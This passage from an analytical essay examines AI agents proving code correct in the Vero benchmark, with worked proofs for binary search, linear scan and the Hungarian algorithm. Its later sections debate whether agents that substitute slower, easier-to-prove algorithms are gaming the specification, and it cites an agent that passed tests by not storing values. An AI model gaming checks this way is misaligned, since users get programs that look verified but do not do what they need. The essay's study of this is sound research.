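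The munkres result could change on another attempt. In an earlier round of the study, an agent left seven of the 79 specifications in a smart-contract project unproved, then proved all of them when it tried again. A stronger model might also find the missing invariant. The models in the study date from August 2026 at the latest, and nobody appears to have published Vero results for newer ones.

Letting agents write their own code hurt more often than it helped. Agents solved 17 projects only with the reference code and 13 only with their own. Claude Opus 4.8 proved 360 fewer specifications in code-and-proof mode than in proof-only mode, while GPT-5.5 proved 42 more at xhigh and 130 more at medium. Writing the programs seems to have taken up time that Claude Opus 4.8 needed for proofs. In a project on Huffman coding, a data compression method, it proved 116 of 127 specifications about the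 reference code but scored zero with its own, because it had left three functions empty and the project would not build without them.

In the Vero runs, agents usually settled on their code in the first half of a run and spent the remaining time on proofs. GPT-5.5 (xhigh), for example, had typically finished its code within 30 minutes. This suggests that agents rarely switch to an easier algorithm after a proof has failed. Ye and colleagues do not give a timeline for the munkres runs, but if those followed the same pattern, the agents chose to list the permutations early on, not after struggling with a faster algorithm.

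Agents also missed chances to make their proofs easier. In a project on polynomials, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own version of a function that removes unneeded terms, and then had to prove that this version agreed with a definition supplied with the project. It returned to this lemma in 16 draft files, changing the proof each time but never the function. Copying the supplied definition would have made the lemma trivial. When time ran out, Claude had proved 17 of the project's 48 specifications.

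## Why a simpler algorithm is easier to prove

In munkres, agents that listed every permutation avoided a difficult invariant and needed only a short induction. A linear scan is easier to prove correct than binary search for the same reason, and both proofs are short enough to give in full.

The task is the search described earlier. The search must return a position such that every element before it is less than the target t, and every element from that position onward is at least t. Positions count from 0.

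### Binary search and its invariant

Dasdan (2026), in *Binary Search Variants*, gives pseudocode for the version in Python's standard library. In slightly simplified form, for a list A of length n:

```
l = 0
r = n
while l < r:
    m = l + (r - l) / 2, rounded down
    if A[m] < t:
        l = m + 1
    else:
        r = m
return l
```

The positions from l to r − 1 form a window of elements that the program has not yet ruled out. With the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and a target of 10, it takes three passes:

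| l | r | m | A[m] | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 | 7 | less than 10, so l becomes 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 13 | at least 10, so r becomes 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 11 | at least 10, so r becomes 4 |

The window is now empty, and the program returns 4, the position of 11.

The proof uses this invariant:

> 0 ≤ l ≤ r ≤ n, every element to the left of the window is less than t, and every element to the right is at least t.

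We have to check six things:

- The invariant holds at the start. The window covers the whole list, so there are no elements on either side of it.
- The program never reads outside the list. Because l is less than r and the division rounds down, m is at least l and less than r.
- Moving l to m + 1 preserves the invariant. The list is in order, so everything before position m is at most A[m], which is less than t. The new l is at most r because m was less than r.
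- Moving r to m preserves the invariant. Everything after position m is at least A[m], which is at least t.
- The loop stops, because each pass makes r − l smaller by at least one.
- The answer is right. When the loop stops, l equals r, and the invariant becomes the specification.

A small coding mistake can break one of these steps. If the program rounded m up instead of down, m would equal r in a window with one element, and r may be past the end of the list. If r is within the list, the program may set r to its current value and repeat the same pass forever.

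Dasdan wrote six faulty searches, and Dafny rejected all of them. One returned as soon as it found an element equal to t, but the program has to find the first copy when the list contains several. Such mistakes are common. In Bentley's classes for professional programmers, about 90% still had bugs in their binary search after thirty minutes of testing and fixing it. A 1988 study found correct code in only 5 of 20 textbooks.

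### The linear scan by induction

A linear scan can work directly on the structure of a list, which is either empty or a first element followed by a shorter list:

```
scan(t, list):
    if list is empty:
        return 0
    x = first element of list
    rest = everything after x
    if x < t:
        return scan(t, rest) + 1
    else:
        return 0
```

We can prove by induction that this program meets the specification for every sorted list. For the empty list it returns 0, and there are no elements to check. For a non-empty list there are two cases.

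If x is at least t, the program returns 0. No elements come before position 0, and every later element is at least x, and therefore at least t.

If x is less than t, the program returns q + 1, where q is its answer for the rest of the list. By the induction hypothesis, q splits the rest correctly. Putting x at the front shifts the rest by one position and adds an element less than t on the left, so q + 1 splits the whole list correctly.

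A linear scan avoids most of the work in the binary search proof. It never looks up an element by position, so it cannot read outside the list, and it has no midpoint to round. It must stop because each call receives a shorter list. Most importantly, the induction hypothesis is just the specification applied to the rest of the list. Binary search needs a more general claim that also covers every intermediate window, because the specification mentions only the final answer.

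The saving depends on how we write the scan. Zhao and colleagues give a linear search in Dafny that loops over positions instead of recursing on a list. Its invariant contains the same claims as the one in Dasdan's Dafny binary search, with different variable names. A more direct loop could drop the claim about elements on the right, but not the one about elements on the left. In both programs Dafny's solver handles most of the remaining reasoning, so an agent working in Dafny would gain little by replacing binary search with this scan. Vero uses Lean, where the agent has to supply much more of the proof.

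### The sortedcontainers project

One of the Vero projects is a translation of sortedcontainers, a Python library of sorted lists, sets and dictionaries. The reference implementation finds positions with a recursive binary search that takes the ends of the search window as inputs. A proof about this function has to cover every window that satisfies the invariant, even though callers start with the whole list.

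When GPT-5.5 (xhigh) wrote its own code, it used the linear scan above and an insertion sort that also recurses on the list. The agent proved all 49 specifications with this 110-line code, whereas it had proved 24 with the reference code. Of the 25 it had not proved with the reference code, 11 concern dictionaries, 7 lists and 7 sets.

Ye and colleagues say that all 25 need the binary search invariant and that no agent supplied it. Their results for individual projects make this doubtful. Claude Opus 4.8 proved 40 of the 49 specifications about the reference code, so it must have proved at least 16 of the 25. Either the model found the invariant or some of the 25 can be proved without it.

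It is also unclear whether GPT-5.5 could have proved the missing specifications. Its final submission contained no proofs of any of the 25, but the agent may have tried and deleted its attempts, or it may never have reached them. The invariant is textbook material, so I expect GPT-5.5 knew it. Applying it throughout a Lean project is more work, and Ye and colleagues do not say how much of that the agent tried.

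The other agents had mixed results when they used their own code instead of the reference: Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 40 specifications to 33, GPT-5.5 (medium) fell from 18 to 15, and Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 11 to 14. Ye and colleagues do not report which algorithms these agents used. The sortedcontainers case is therefore good evidence that a substitution can make proofs easier, but the difference between 49 and 24 is a poor estimate of how much easier.

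### Recursion that follows the data

The scan is easy to prove correct largely because its recursion follows the structure of the list. Each call removes the first element, and each step of an induction on the list adds one to the front. Binary search jumps to the middle, so its recursive calls don't match the steps of that induction.

Lean treats two kinds of recursion differently. According to Lean's reference manual, when a function calls itself only on parts of its input, Lean can justify the recursion from the structure of the data. It can also replace a call with its result by applying the definition. When a function instead relies on some quantity getting smaller, such as the width of a window, Lean needs a proof that the quantity shrinks. The equation relating a call to its result may then have to be proved separately.

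Lean often finds these arguments automatically, and other provers have similar tools. Rocq, formerly called Coq, has a command that generates an induction principle from a function's pattern of recursion. For binary search, this would give one case for each half of the window. The person writing the proof would still have to work out the claim about the elements on either side.

Finding the right claim to prove by induction can be difficult even when the recursion follows the data. In Vero's deposit_sc project, a smart contract, one specification requires that making a batch of deposits gives the same result as making them one at a time. A direct induction on the batch fails because each step also depends on the contract still being in a valid state. GPT-5.5 (xhigh) had to prove five facts together, including that the state stays valid and that certain settings do not change. An agent that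 chooses a simpler algorithm may not need to find such a combination.

Ye and colleagues measured how much these layers of reasoning matter by counting how many helper lemmas GPT-5.5 (xhigh) had stacked on top of each other to prove each specification about the reference code. They then looked at how often the other runs proved the same specifications:

| Lemmas in the longest chain | Own code | Reference code |
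|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 80% |
| Four or more | 51% | 39% |

Agents succeed less often on long chains in both modes. The drop is somewhat smaller when they write their own code, which is consistent with simpler code sometimes shortening the chain. But the comparison does not isolate that effect, because agents in that mode also lose time writing code.

### Code close to the specification

Some programs are easy to prove because they do almost exactly what the specification describes. Raising a number to a power is a simple example. We can define bᵉ recursively:

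> b⁰ = 1, and bᵉ = b × bᵉ⁻¹ when e is greater than 0.

A program that copies this definition is correct by definition. It also needs a million multiplications to compute a millionth power.

A faster method squares the base and halves the exponent whenever the exponent is even. To compute 3¹⁰, it rewrites the power as 9⁵ and takes out one factor of 9, leaving 9 × 9⁴. Squaring twice more gives 9 × 6,561 = 59,049. For a millionth power, the method needs fewer than 40 multiplications.

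mmapped.blog's *Kirk, Scotty, and Spock* describes how Claude proved this method correct in SPARK, a language and set of tools for verified software. The program keeps a partial result, a current base B and a remaining exponent E. Its invariant is:

> result × Bᴱ = the power we want.

In the example, after the algorithm takes out the first factor, result is 9, B is 9 and E is 4, and 9 × 9⁴ equals 3¹⁰. To show that squaring preserves the invariant, Claude also had to prove that Bᴱ = (B²)ᴱᐟ² when E is even, which requires a separate induction. Claude did the work in about an hour with guidance from the blog's author, and much of that time was spent waiting for the prover.

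This difficulty arises because the faster program looks so little like the specification, not from the specification itself, which is one line long. The permutation search in munkres likewise stays close to its specification.

### Lemmas already in a library

An agent can also save work by choosing code for which the necessary proofs already exist. The calls to Lean's merge sort in the sequences and linked_list projects are examples. The library proofs are available whichever code the agent uses, but they don't directly apply to a different merge sort supplied by a benchmark.

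An algorithm doesn't have to be slow to be easier to prove. A proved library routine can be faster and easier to use than a simple program written from scratch. GPT-5.5 (xhigh) used such a routine in the sequences project, but in sortedcontainers it wrote its own insertion sort, even though the library's merge sort might have worked.

A difficult proof does not force an agent to give up the fast algorithm. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to verify 37 complex algorithms, mostly for graphs and systems that move between states. One was the Hopcroft–Tarjan test for whether a network stays connected after the removal of any two nodes. A person approved the pseudocode and specification for each algorithm, and software checks then stopped Claude from changing either without permission.

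Before attempting a proof, Claude tested its proposed invariants on random runs of a Python version. Many of the verifications took between a few hours and a few days of interactive work. Vero's agents used older models and had 90 minutes per project, with no human help. Wesselink and colleagues' results suggest that much of the benefit of substitution is the time it saves, and that agents with more time could often prove the harder program.

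### When agents write their code

Vero's agents usually settled on their code in the first half of a run. After two minutes, GPT-5.5 (xhigh) had written a median of 45 lines of implementation code, out of a final 65. In the last hour, its proofs grew from 883 lines to 1,077. Claude Sonnet 5 added only 5 lines of implementation code after the first hour, while its proofs nearly doubled in length.

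These figures are medians over many projects, so a late switch in any one project might not show up in them. A line count also stays the same if an agent replaces a function with another of equal length, and a linear scan is about as long as a binary search.

In galoistools, the project on polynomials, Claude Opus 4.8 tried to prove the same lemma in 16 draft files instead of replacing its own function with the supplied definition. The function removes leading zeros from a list of coefficients.

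Claude left 76 draft files in all, with attempts at 42 lemmas. It sometimes worked on something else before coming back to this one.

Replacing the function might not have been enough to finish the project. Three other lemmas each appear in 12 or 13 files, and no agent proved all 48 specifications in either mode. But it would have removed one obstacle with very little work. The SPARK experiment shows how useful a fresh start can be. Claude's first version of the exponentiation code and its proof ran to more than 130 lines, but when it started over, it needed only 50.

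### How deliberate the substitutions are

Ye and colleagues write that the strongest agents exploit their freedom to choose an algorithm, but that agents treat their code as fixed once they have written it. Both can be true if an agent chooses the algorithm at the start, with the proofs in mind.

In sortedcontainers, GPT-5.5 named its linear scan linearBisectLeft. To bisect is to cut in two, which a linear scan does not do, so the name is a small clue that the model knew it was writing a linear version of a function that normally uses binary search. The name does not show why the model wrote it that way.

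An agent could write the same code without thinking about proofs. The first program it thinks of may be one that closely follows the specification it was given. In Lean, the usual way to process a list is also to recurse from the front, partly because reaching the middle element means stepping through everything before it. Since the agents did not receive the reference code, they may not have compared their algorithm with a faster one.

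The galoistools case suggests that if agents choose code to suit their proofs, they don't do so consistently. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided the Hungarian algorithm in munkres, but in galoistools it kept a definition that made its proofs harder.

Draft files might have recorded some of this planning, but GPT-5.5 (xhigh) left such files in only 2 of its 86 runs. Ye and colleagues do not report what any agent wrote about its choice of algorithm.

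A better test would give the same agents the same projects with and without the requirement to write proofs. If an agent repeatedly wrote the Hungarian algorithm when it only had to produce working code, but listed permutations when it also had to prove the result optimal, we could conclude that the proof requirement was changing its choice. Vero has no mode in which agents write code without proofs, so it can't be used for this comparison. Even a clear result would not show whether the agent knew that the user wanted a fast program.

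## What a program gives up in speed to be easy to prove

Suppose an agent gets credit only for finished proofs. Among all the programs that satisfy the specification, it does best by choosing the one that is easiest to prove correct, however slowly that program runs. A user who runs the program every day cares more about speed, because the proof only has to be done once.

In munkres the two interests conflict sharply, but fast code is not always harder to prove. The formula for adding up fourth powers is both faster than the loop and easier to verify. There is also a limit on how much harder a fast program can be. If we have already proved that a slow program g satisfies S, we can prove the same of f by showing that f and g always give the same output. So, if w measures the shortest proof and we ignore the line or two needed to combine the parts:

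> w(f) ≤ w(g) + the work of proving that f and g agree.

One can prove a fast program correct by proving a slower one correct and then proving that the two give the same output for every input. The fast program is therefore much harder to prove than the slow one only if the proof that they agree is also hard.

### One specification, two very different programs

Henniger and colleagues ran an experiment with Djinnlang in September 2026 that shows how much two verified programs can differ in speed. They had an AI model write three specifications, checked them, and gave each to two agents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in Codex. The first specification was for the Sudoku solver described earlier. The second was for LZ77, a compression method, and required the shortest possible encoding, so that programs could differ in speed but not in how well they compressed.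 The third was for an interpreter for a small language.

Each agent first produced a verified program, then had one round to make it faster without breaking the proof. Both agents proved everything required of them. The table shows each program before and after that round, with running times for a set of hard puzzles, 4 MB of text and a billion interpreter steps.

| Program | Agent | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Seconds |
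|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Claude Fable 5.1 | 303 → 448 | 929 → 1,274 | 0.65 → 0.13 |
| Sudoku | GPT-6 Astra | 76 → 197 | 348 → 468 | over 900 → 47.84 |
| LZ77 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 448 → 545 | 2,339 → 2,585 | 0.91 → 0.63 |
| LZ77 | GPT-6 Astra | 72 → 210 | 206 → 356 | crashed → 25.63 |
| Interpreter | Claude Fable 5.1 | 257 → 1,440 | 655 → 2,564 | 76.9 → 18.5 |
| Interpreter | GPT-6 Astra | 187 → 359 | 395 → 514 | 211.7 → 189.3 |

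Henniger and colleagues stopped GPT-6 Astra's first Sudoku solver after 15 minutes, before it had finished. The model's first LZ77 program had a complete proof, but it ran out of stack memory after about a tenth of a second on every test file. Dafny had checked that the program finishes, but not that the computer has enough memory for it. Even after optimization, GPT-6 Astra's Sudoku solver took about 370 times as long as Claude's.

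Speed didn't count in the first round, much like for an agent that gets credit only for proofs. Yet Claude's first Sudoku solver took less than a second. An agent with no reason to care about speed may still write a fast program, perhaps out of habit.

Optimizing made the proofs longer in all six cases, but the code grew proportionally more, so the number of lines of proof per line of code fell every time. That fall is partly an artifact, because the proofs also have to show that the specification allows exactly one output, and that part need not grow with the program. Each net added line of code came with between 0.7 and 2.5 net added lines of proof. By this measure, the optimized code was longer but not unusually hard to verify.

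The comparison between the two agents is much weaker evidence of a trade-off between speed and ease of proof. Claude spent 6.3 hours on its first LZ77 program, and GPT-6 Astra spent 23 minutes. At list prices, Claude's three first versions cost $360 and its optimization round another $666, while GPT-6 Astra's cost about $16 and $23. These costs are not fully comparable, because most of Claude's came from a type of charge that Codex does not record. Henniger and colleagues say it is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra would have caught up with the same time budget. Its programs may have been slow because it stopped early rather than because it was looking for easy proofs.

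Neither agent replaced a reference algorithm, because there was none. The experiment shows that programs with complete proofs can differ enormously in speed, but it doesn't measure how much speed an agent gives up for an easier proof.

### Proof size in a JavaScript engine

*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a project in which optimization seems to have made a proof much longer. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a small JavaScript engine in C, along with a Lean proof that no input can make it crash. The proof does not show that the engine computes the right answers. The engine includes a just-in-time compiler, which translates heavily used parts of a program into machine code while the program runs. The initial version had about 45 lines of Lean for every line of C. The final version had 75, and Ebner writes that the proof grew fastest with the optimizations added in between.

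However, the final count includes a second complete proof, for x86-64 processors. The version for the original processor type, RISC-V, has about 221,000 lines of Lean and 5,400 lines of C, or about 41 lines of Lean for each line of C. That ratio is slightly lower than it was before the optimizations.

The two versions of the compiler suggest that optimization affects the length of the proof less than the choice of processor does. The x86-64 compiler lacks three of the main optimizations in the RISC-V one, but its proof is about twice as long, at 101,000 lines against 51,000. Ebner attributes this partly to the fact that each x86-64 instruction does more than a RISC-V instruction. A single x86-64 addition may read memory, compute a sum and set six flags, and the proof must track the flags that later instructions use.

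### A verified program as fast as an unverified one

Some verified programs give up no speed at all. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, reports one that checks the work of SAT solvers, which are programs that decide whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once. If they can, the solver gives an example. If they can't, it can write a certificate, a list of small steps that end in a contradiction. Take these four conditions:

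- x or y
- x or not y
- not x or y
- not x or not y

The first two conditions imply x, because if x were false, y would have to be both true and false. But if x is true, the last two conditions lead to the same contradiction. A certificate lists these two steps and the conditions each one uses, so a checker can confirm the steps without searching.

AI agents first wrote a simple reference version of the checker in Isabelle, another proof assistant, then wrote a fast version in Rust and verified it with Verus. Philipp compared the fast version with lrat-trim, the fastest unverified checker, on 65 certificates of up to 4.6 GB. The two were about equally fast on one processor thread. With eight threads, the verified checker took 38% of lrat-trim's time. Philipp ran these tests on one laptop that was also doing other work, and calls the timings indicative.

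This speed required extra proofs. For example, to check many steps in parallel, the agents had to prove that it is enough for each step to be valid on its own. They could prove the fast method correct for only the common case, because the program goes back to checking steps one after another when it finds anything unusual in a certificate.

The same trick would have worked in munkres. The Hungarian algorithm produces its own certificate, namely the amounts it has subtracted from each row and column. An agent could have written a program that does the following:

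1. Run the Hungarian algorithm, with no proof that it works.
2. Check that the result gives every worker a different job, that no entry in the table is negative after the subtractions, and that the chosen entries are all zero.
3. If the check succeeds, return the result. Otherwise, try every permutation.

This program always returns an assignment with the lowest cost. If the check succeeds, the argument from the three-worker example shows that no assignment has a lower cost. If the check fails, the induction for the permutation search applies. The proof needs no invariant for the algorithm's six states, and Lean would accept the loop because a counter stops it.

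If the Hungarian algorithm is written correctly, the check always succeeds and the program takes on the order of n³ steps. The proof would be only a little longer than the one the three agents wrote, and the program could handle hundreds of workers instead of about a dozen. But proving a time bound would be much harder, because the proof would have to show that the program never needs the permutation search, and that requires the invariant the agents avoided.

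### Proofs for about a dollar each

If proofs of fast programs become easy enough, agents may have little reason to look for slower ones. The best evidence on this comes from *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,006 programming-contest problems, each with a formal specification and a Rust program. An online judge had accepted every program, so all were fast enough for the contest. Xie and colleagues gave ten AI models the specifications and programs and asked for proofs in Verus. The best model, GPT-5.5, proved 13.82% of the programs correct at the first attempt. On a sample of 200 problems, it reached 48.5% after ten rounds of repair.

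By October 2026 agents had solved the whole benchmark. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the programs and specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems for the 1,007 problems then in the collection. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. For the hardest group of problems the median cost was $2.63, about three times as much as for the easiest. A second run, which tried a cheaper model first, reduced the average cost to about 48 cents. Serbanuta and colleagues work for the company that makes the translation tool, but Lean's kernel checked every proof.

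The agents were not allowed to change the programs, so the proofs are about code chosen for its speed. However, Serbanuta and colleagues changed 26 of the programs so that the tool could translate them. In 22 of these, they changed only how the program stores text or pairs of values. In two others, they replaced hash tables with lookups in plain lists, because the standard hash tables would have brought unproved assumptions into the Lean proofs. A hash table finds an item in roughly constant time, while searching a list takes longer as the list grows, so those two programs are probably slower than the originals.

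The results may also make fast programs look easier to prove than they usually are. Xie and colleagues built the benchmark by giving an agent 20 minutes to verify each problem, then another 20 minutes with an expert's help. They discarded 354 problems that were still unproved. The largest group of these, 159 problems, failed because they required proving that an algorithm finds the best possible solution. Agents also could not prove this about the reference code in munkres. The remaining programs are short, with a median of 33 lines, while the munkres reference has 409.

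Still, agents have clearly become much better at writing these proofs since the summer. If an agent can finish either proof and has no other goal, it has no reason to prefer the slower program or the faster one, unless it is short of time or penalized for extra work. With larger programs, even a strong agent may run out of time, so it again has a reason to write the slower program, which is easier to prove.

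Programs can also be slow for reasons unrelated to proof. Xie and colleagues asked the models to write programs without proving anything, and stopped any program that took more than a second on a test. Given only an English description, the models wrote almost no programs that were too slow. When they also had the formal specification, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 42 programs that timed out and GPT-5.5 wrote 24, out of 1,006.

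Xie and colleagues suggest that the models turn a specification's logical conditions directly into code. A condition such as "no other assignment costs less" becomes a loop over all assignments. If this is what happened in munkres, making proofs easier would not have changed the agents' choice. However, the number of timeouts is small, and they occurred on different problems and in a different language from munkres.

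### Refinement, with the assignment problem as an example

Refinement is an old way to get both a fast program and a manageable proof. We first prove a simple program correct, then prove that a faster program gives the same results. Users run only the fast program, and the slow one remains as a definition in the proof.

In the assignment problem, "the same results" has to mean the same total cost, because two different assignments can tie. Let slow be the permutation search and fast the Hungarian algorithm. The aim is to prove:

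> for every table of costs C, the cost of fast(C) equals the cost of slow(C).

**Stage 1: the slow program.** We prove that slow(C) always has the lowest cost. Three of the Vero agents did this.

**Stage 2: a test for the lowest cost.** Let C[i, j] be the cost of giving worker i job j. Let u[i] be the total amount subtracted from row i, and v[j] the total amount subtracted from column j. Suppose that

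> C[i, j] ≥ u[i] + v[j] for every i and j.

As in the three-worker example, no assignment can then cost less than the sum of all the u's and v's. An assignment that uses only entries where the two sides are equal costs exactly that sum, which therefore equals slow(C). The proof takes a few lines and doesn't depend on how anyone found the u's and v's.

Stage 3 outlines the fast algorithm, a version of the Hungarian algorithm that records only u, v and the marked zeros. We have to show that each step keeps the inequality true. Moving marks doesn't affect it, so the only difficult step is the adjustment that creates a new zero.

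For the adjustment, the algorithm picks a set of rows R and a set of columns K such that every zero in the rows of R lies in a column of K. Let d be the smallest entry that is in a row of R but not in a column of K. The algorithm adds d to u for each row in R and subtracts d from v for each column in K. The remaining entries, C[i, j] − u[i] − v[j], change as follows:

| | Column in K | Column not in K |
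|---|---|---|
| Row in R | no change | falls by d |
| Row not in R | rises by d | no change |

Every entry that decreases was at least d, so none becomes negative, and at least one becomes zero. The algorithm also chooses R and K so that no marked zero increases.

Here is a small example. Two workers have these costs:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Worker 2 | 2 | 7 |

Subtracting 4 from the first row and 2 from the second leaves 0, 3 and 0, 5. Both zeros are in the first column, so they don't allow a complete assignment. We take both rows as R and the first column as K, so d is 3. The adjustment turns the rows into 0, 0 and 0, 2. Now worker 1 can take job 2 and worker 2 can take job 1, at a cost of 7 + 2 = 9. The row amounts are 7 and 5 and the column amounts are −3 and 0, which also add up to 9, so it follows from stage 2 that this is the lowest possible cost.

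We also have to show that the algorithm finishes. R always has more rows than K has columns, so each adjustment raises the sum of the u's and v's by at least d. The sum can never exceed the lowest cost. If all costs are whole numbers, the number of adjustments is therefore limited. (This limit is too crude to show that the counter in Vero's reference code never runs out, which needs a more careful count.)

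In Stage 4, the final stage, we show that the real 409-line program follows the outline. After each pass through the program's loop, its tables and marks must describe a situation that the outline could also have reached. This part is long, but it doesn't involve the lowest cost.

Ebner divided the SafeJIT proof in a similar way. One part shows that a model of the compiler, written in Lean, produces only safe code. Another shows that the compiler's machine code does exactly what the model does. For RISC-V, the second part takes about 12,000 lines. Ebner reports that its length grows with the amount of code in the compiler but not with the sophistication of the compiler's analysis.

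Refinement still requires proving the difficult invariant in munkres. The inequality in stage 2 is part of it, and stages 3 and 4 supply the rest. The total proof may be longer than a direct one, but an agent can finish and check each piece separately, starting with the easy one.

An agent that lists every permutation has completed stage 1. In Vero, it had proved every specification by that point, so it could earn no more credit by continuing.

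### Fast cryptography from simple programs

Most people with a web browser have already used code that relies on refinement. Secure connections depend on arithmetic with numbers hundreds of bits long, where only the remainder after division by a fixed prime p matters. The specification for addition is one line, (x + y) mod p, but fast programs split each number into several pieces and use shortcuts to avoid division.

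One shortcut for finding remainders also works with decimal numbers. Dividing 100 by 99 leaves a remainder of 1, so 4,321 leaves the same remainder as 43 + 21, which is 64. Programs use the same shortcut for the prime 2¹²⁷ − 1, because dividing 2¹²⁷ by that prime also leaves a remainder of 1.

Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2020), in *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, describe Fiat Cryptography, a system that produces such programs and their proofs. They wrote general versions of the algorithms in Rocq and proved them correct for every suitable prime and every way of splitting up the numbers. These are short and readable but slow, partly because they store the pieces of each number in lists.

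A compiler then specializes them. If every number has three pieces, for example, an addition routine that works through two lists becomes three separate additions with no lists. The compiler also works out how large each intermediate result can get and chooses a variable of the right size. Erbsen and colleagues proved each of these transformations correct once, so a new prime needs no new proof.

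They tested the result on a standard operation with Curve25519, a widely used system for agreeing on secret keys. Their C code took 152,195 processor cycles. This was faster than the best-known handwritten C, which took 168,502, but slower than the fastest handwritten assembly code (individual processor instructions), which took 121,444. Google adopted the C code for Chrome, and by 2020 about half of the secure connections that browsers opened worldwide relied on it.

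*CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) later used random search to look for faster assembly code. It makes small changes to a program, such as reordering its instructions, times each new version on the actual processor, and keeps it if it is faster. A separate checker then confirms that the final version computes the same function as the program from Fiat Cryptography. The developers have proved the checker itself correct, so nobody has to write a proof for each new program. For Curve25519 and the curve used in Bitcoin, the search produced the fastest known code on two generations of Intel processors.

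CryptOpt reverses the incentive of an agent that gets credit only for proofs. Its search minimizes t(f) and counts only programs that pass the correctness check. This works because the checker only has to compare short stretches of loop-free code, and because the search changes the instructions but keeps the underlying algorithm. Replacing a permutation search with the Hungarian algorithm is a much bigger change, and someone still has to find the invariant for the correctness proof.

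## Whether substitution is gaming or legitimate freedom

The agents that listed every permutation in munkres wrote correct programs with valid proofs, and the formal specification did not require speed. They may have avoided the hard part of the task or used a freedom it allowed. Zhao and colleagues say that models game the verifier when they verify a simpler algorithm than the one requested. Ye and colleagues mostly treat substitution as a legitimate choice with a drawback.

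### The argument that it is gaming

By Krakovna and colleagues' definition, an agent games a specification when it satisfies the literal statement without achieving what the author intended. Applied to munkres, the argument runs:

1. The specification stands in for something its author wanted.
2. The author wanted the Hungarian algorithm, or at least a program about as fast.
3. The agents' program satisfies the specification but is not what the author wanted.
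4. So the agents gamed the specification.

The first premise is hard to deny. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that written requirements record only part of what people want, because people often notice an obvious requirement only when a program breaks it. In one of their examples, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values under names and returns them on request. The agent made it six times as fast by not storing the values. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program could regenerate them on demand, and it passed every correctness test. Krentsel and colleagues admit that they had not thought to require the program to store data.

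That program would fail on the first unpredictable value. The permutation search gives a correct answer for every table of costs, so it can fall short of anyone's intention only in the time and memory it needs.

The second premise is weaker than it looks. Ye and colleagues describe code-and-proof mode as one in which an agent can rework its code to make it easier to prove, and they did not give agents the reference implementation in that mode. Some evidence does support the premise. The original library's documentation rejects the permutation search because it does not scale, and Ye and colleagues based their specifications on such documentation. They also hope that Vero will help agents produce verified software "at practical scale".

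A reference implementation is also poor evidence of what anyone wanted. Few users of munkres would care how it keeps track of its marked zeros. Users plausibly want a program that is fast enough for their problems. If we put that in the second premise, whether the argument succeeds depends on how large those problems are.

Some definitions also require a particular cause. Krentsel and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" only when a program is selected because behavior that people would reject improves its score. Nobody has shown that the need for a proof led the agents to the permutation search. Krakovna and colleagues' definition does not require a particular cause.

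### The specification as a contract

On the opposing view, a specification is a contract. The caller promises inputs that satisfy the precondition, the implementer promises outputs that satisfy the postcondition, and everything else is up to the implementer. In the early 1970s, David Parnas argued for a similar division under the name "information hiding", in which each part of a program conceals its design decisions so that programmers can change one part without touching the others. Tony Hoare, Carroll Morgan and others later developed theories of refinement, in which any program that satisfies a specification may replace it.

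This freedom lets a programmer replace a linear scan with binary search inside a library without telling its users. It also lets the programmer replace binary search with a linear scan. If we wanted to permit only improvements, we would have to define "improvement" in the specification.

An author who wants speed should ask for it in the specification, because the author usually knows how large the inputs will be and the agent may not. An agent that guesses can also invent a requirement nobody has. Krentsel and colleagues class this as hallucination and give the example of a store that deletes entries after thirty days although no one asked for that. An agent that assumed every user wanted the fastest known algorithm could use its whole budget on a proof nobody needed and finish nothing. Part of the appeal of formal verification is also that a program passes or fails regardless of what anyone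 thinks the author intended.

Some researchers already accept that the burden lies with whoever writes the task. When Tan found models exploiting weak specifications, the remedy was to filter those tasks out of the training data. The designers of *CLEVER* tried to write specifications that no vacuous program could satisfy. Ye and colleagues go further and suggest that an agent that keeps failing to prove a lemma, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in galoistools, should reconsider its code instead of its proof. (In that case the change would probably have cost no speed.)

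A weakness of the contract view is that a specification of inputs and outputs omits running time, which affects the user. Information hiding covers only decisions that the user of a program doesn't need to know about. A caller rarely needs to know whether a function uses a loop or recursion, but does need to know if it will take 77 years to run.

A defender of the contract view can reply that authors should then state the missing requirement, as some do. The C++ standard, for example, requires the language's main sorting function to use on the order of n log n comparisons. But no author can include everything. Krentsel and colleagues compare requirements to contracts in economics, which cannot cover every contingency. Commercial law partly solves this problem with implied terms, so a kettle buyer does not have to specify that the kettle must hold water.

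The dispute is then about which expectations an agent should treat as implied. A reasonable test is to call a substitution "gaming" if the specification's author would reject the program on learning how it works and the agent could have known this from what it was given. If the author would reject the program but the agent had no way to know, the program is still unsuitable, but the fault lies in the specification. This test is stricter than Krakovna and colleagues' definition, which does not consider what the agent could have known.

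### What the agents were told

Zhao and colleagues give each model a description of the task in words as well as a formal specification. One task is to find the maximum flow through a network, the most that can travel from a source to a destination when every link has a limited capacity. In the Dafny and Verus versions, the empty space for the code contains a comment with the instruction to implement and verify the Edmonds–Karp algorithm.

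This algorithm repeatedly finds a path with spare capacity and sends as much along it as possible. It always picks a path with the fewest links. The answer does not depend on that choice, but the running time can. Take a network with source S, destination T and two points in between, A and B:

| Link | Capacity |
|---|---|
| S to A | 100,000 |
| S to B | 100,000 |
| A to T | 100,000 |
| B to T | 100,000 |
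| A to B | 1 |

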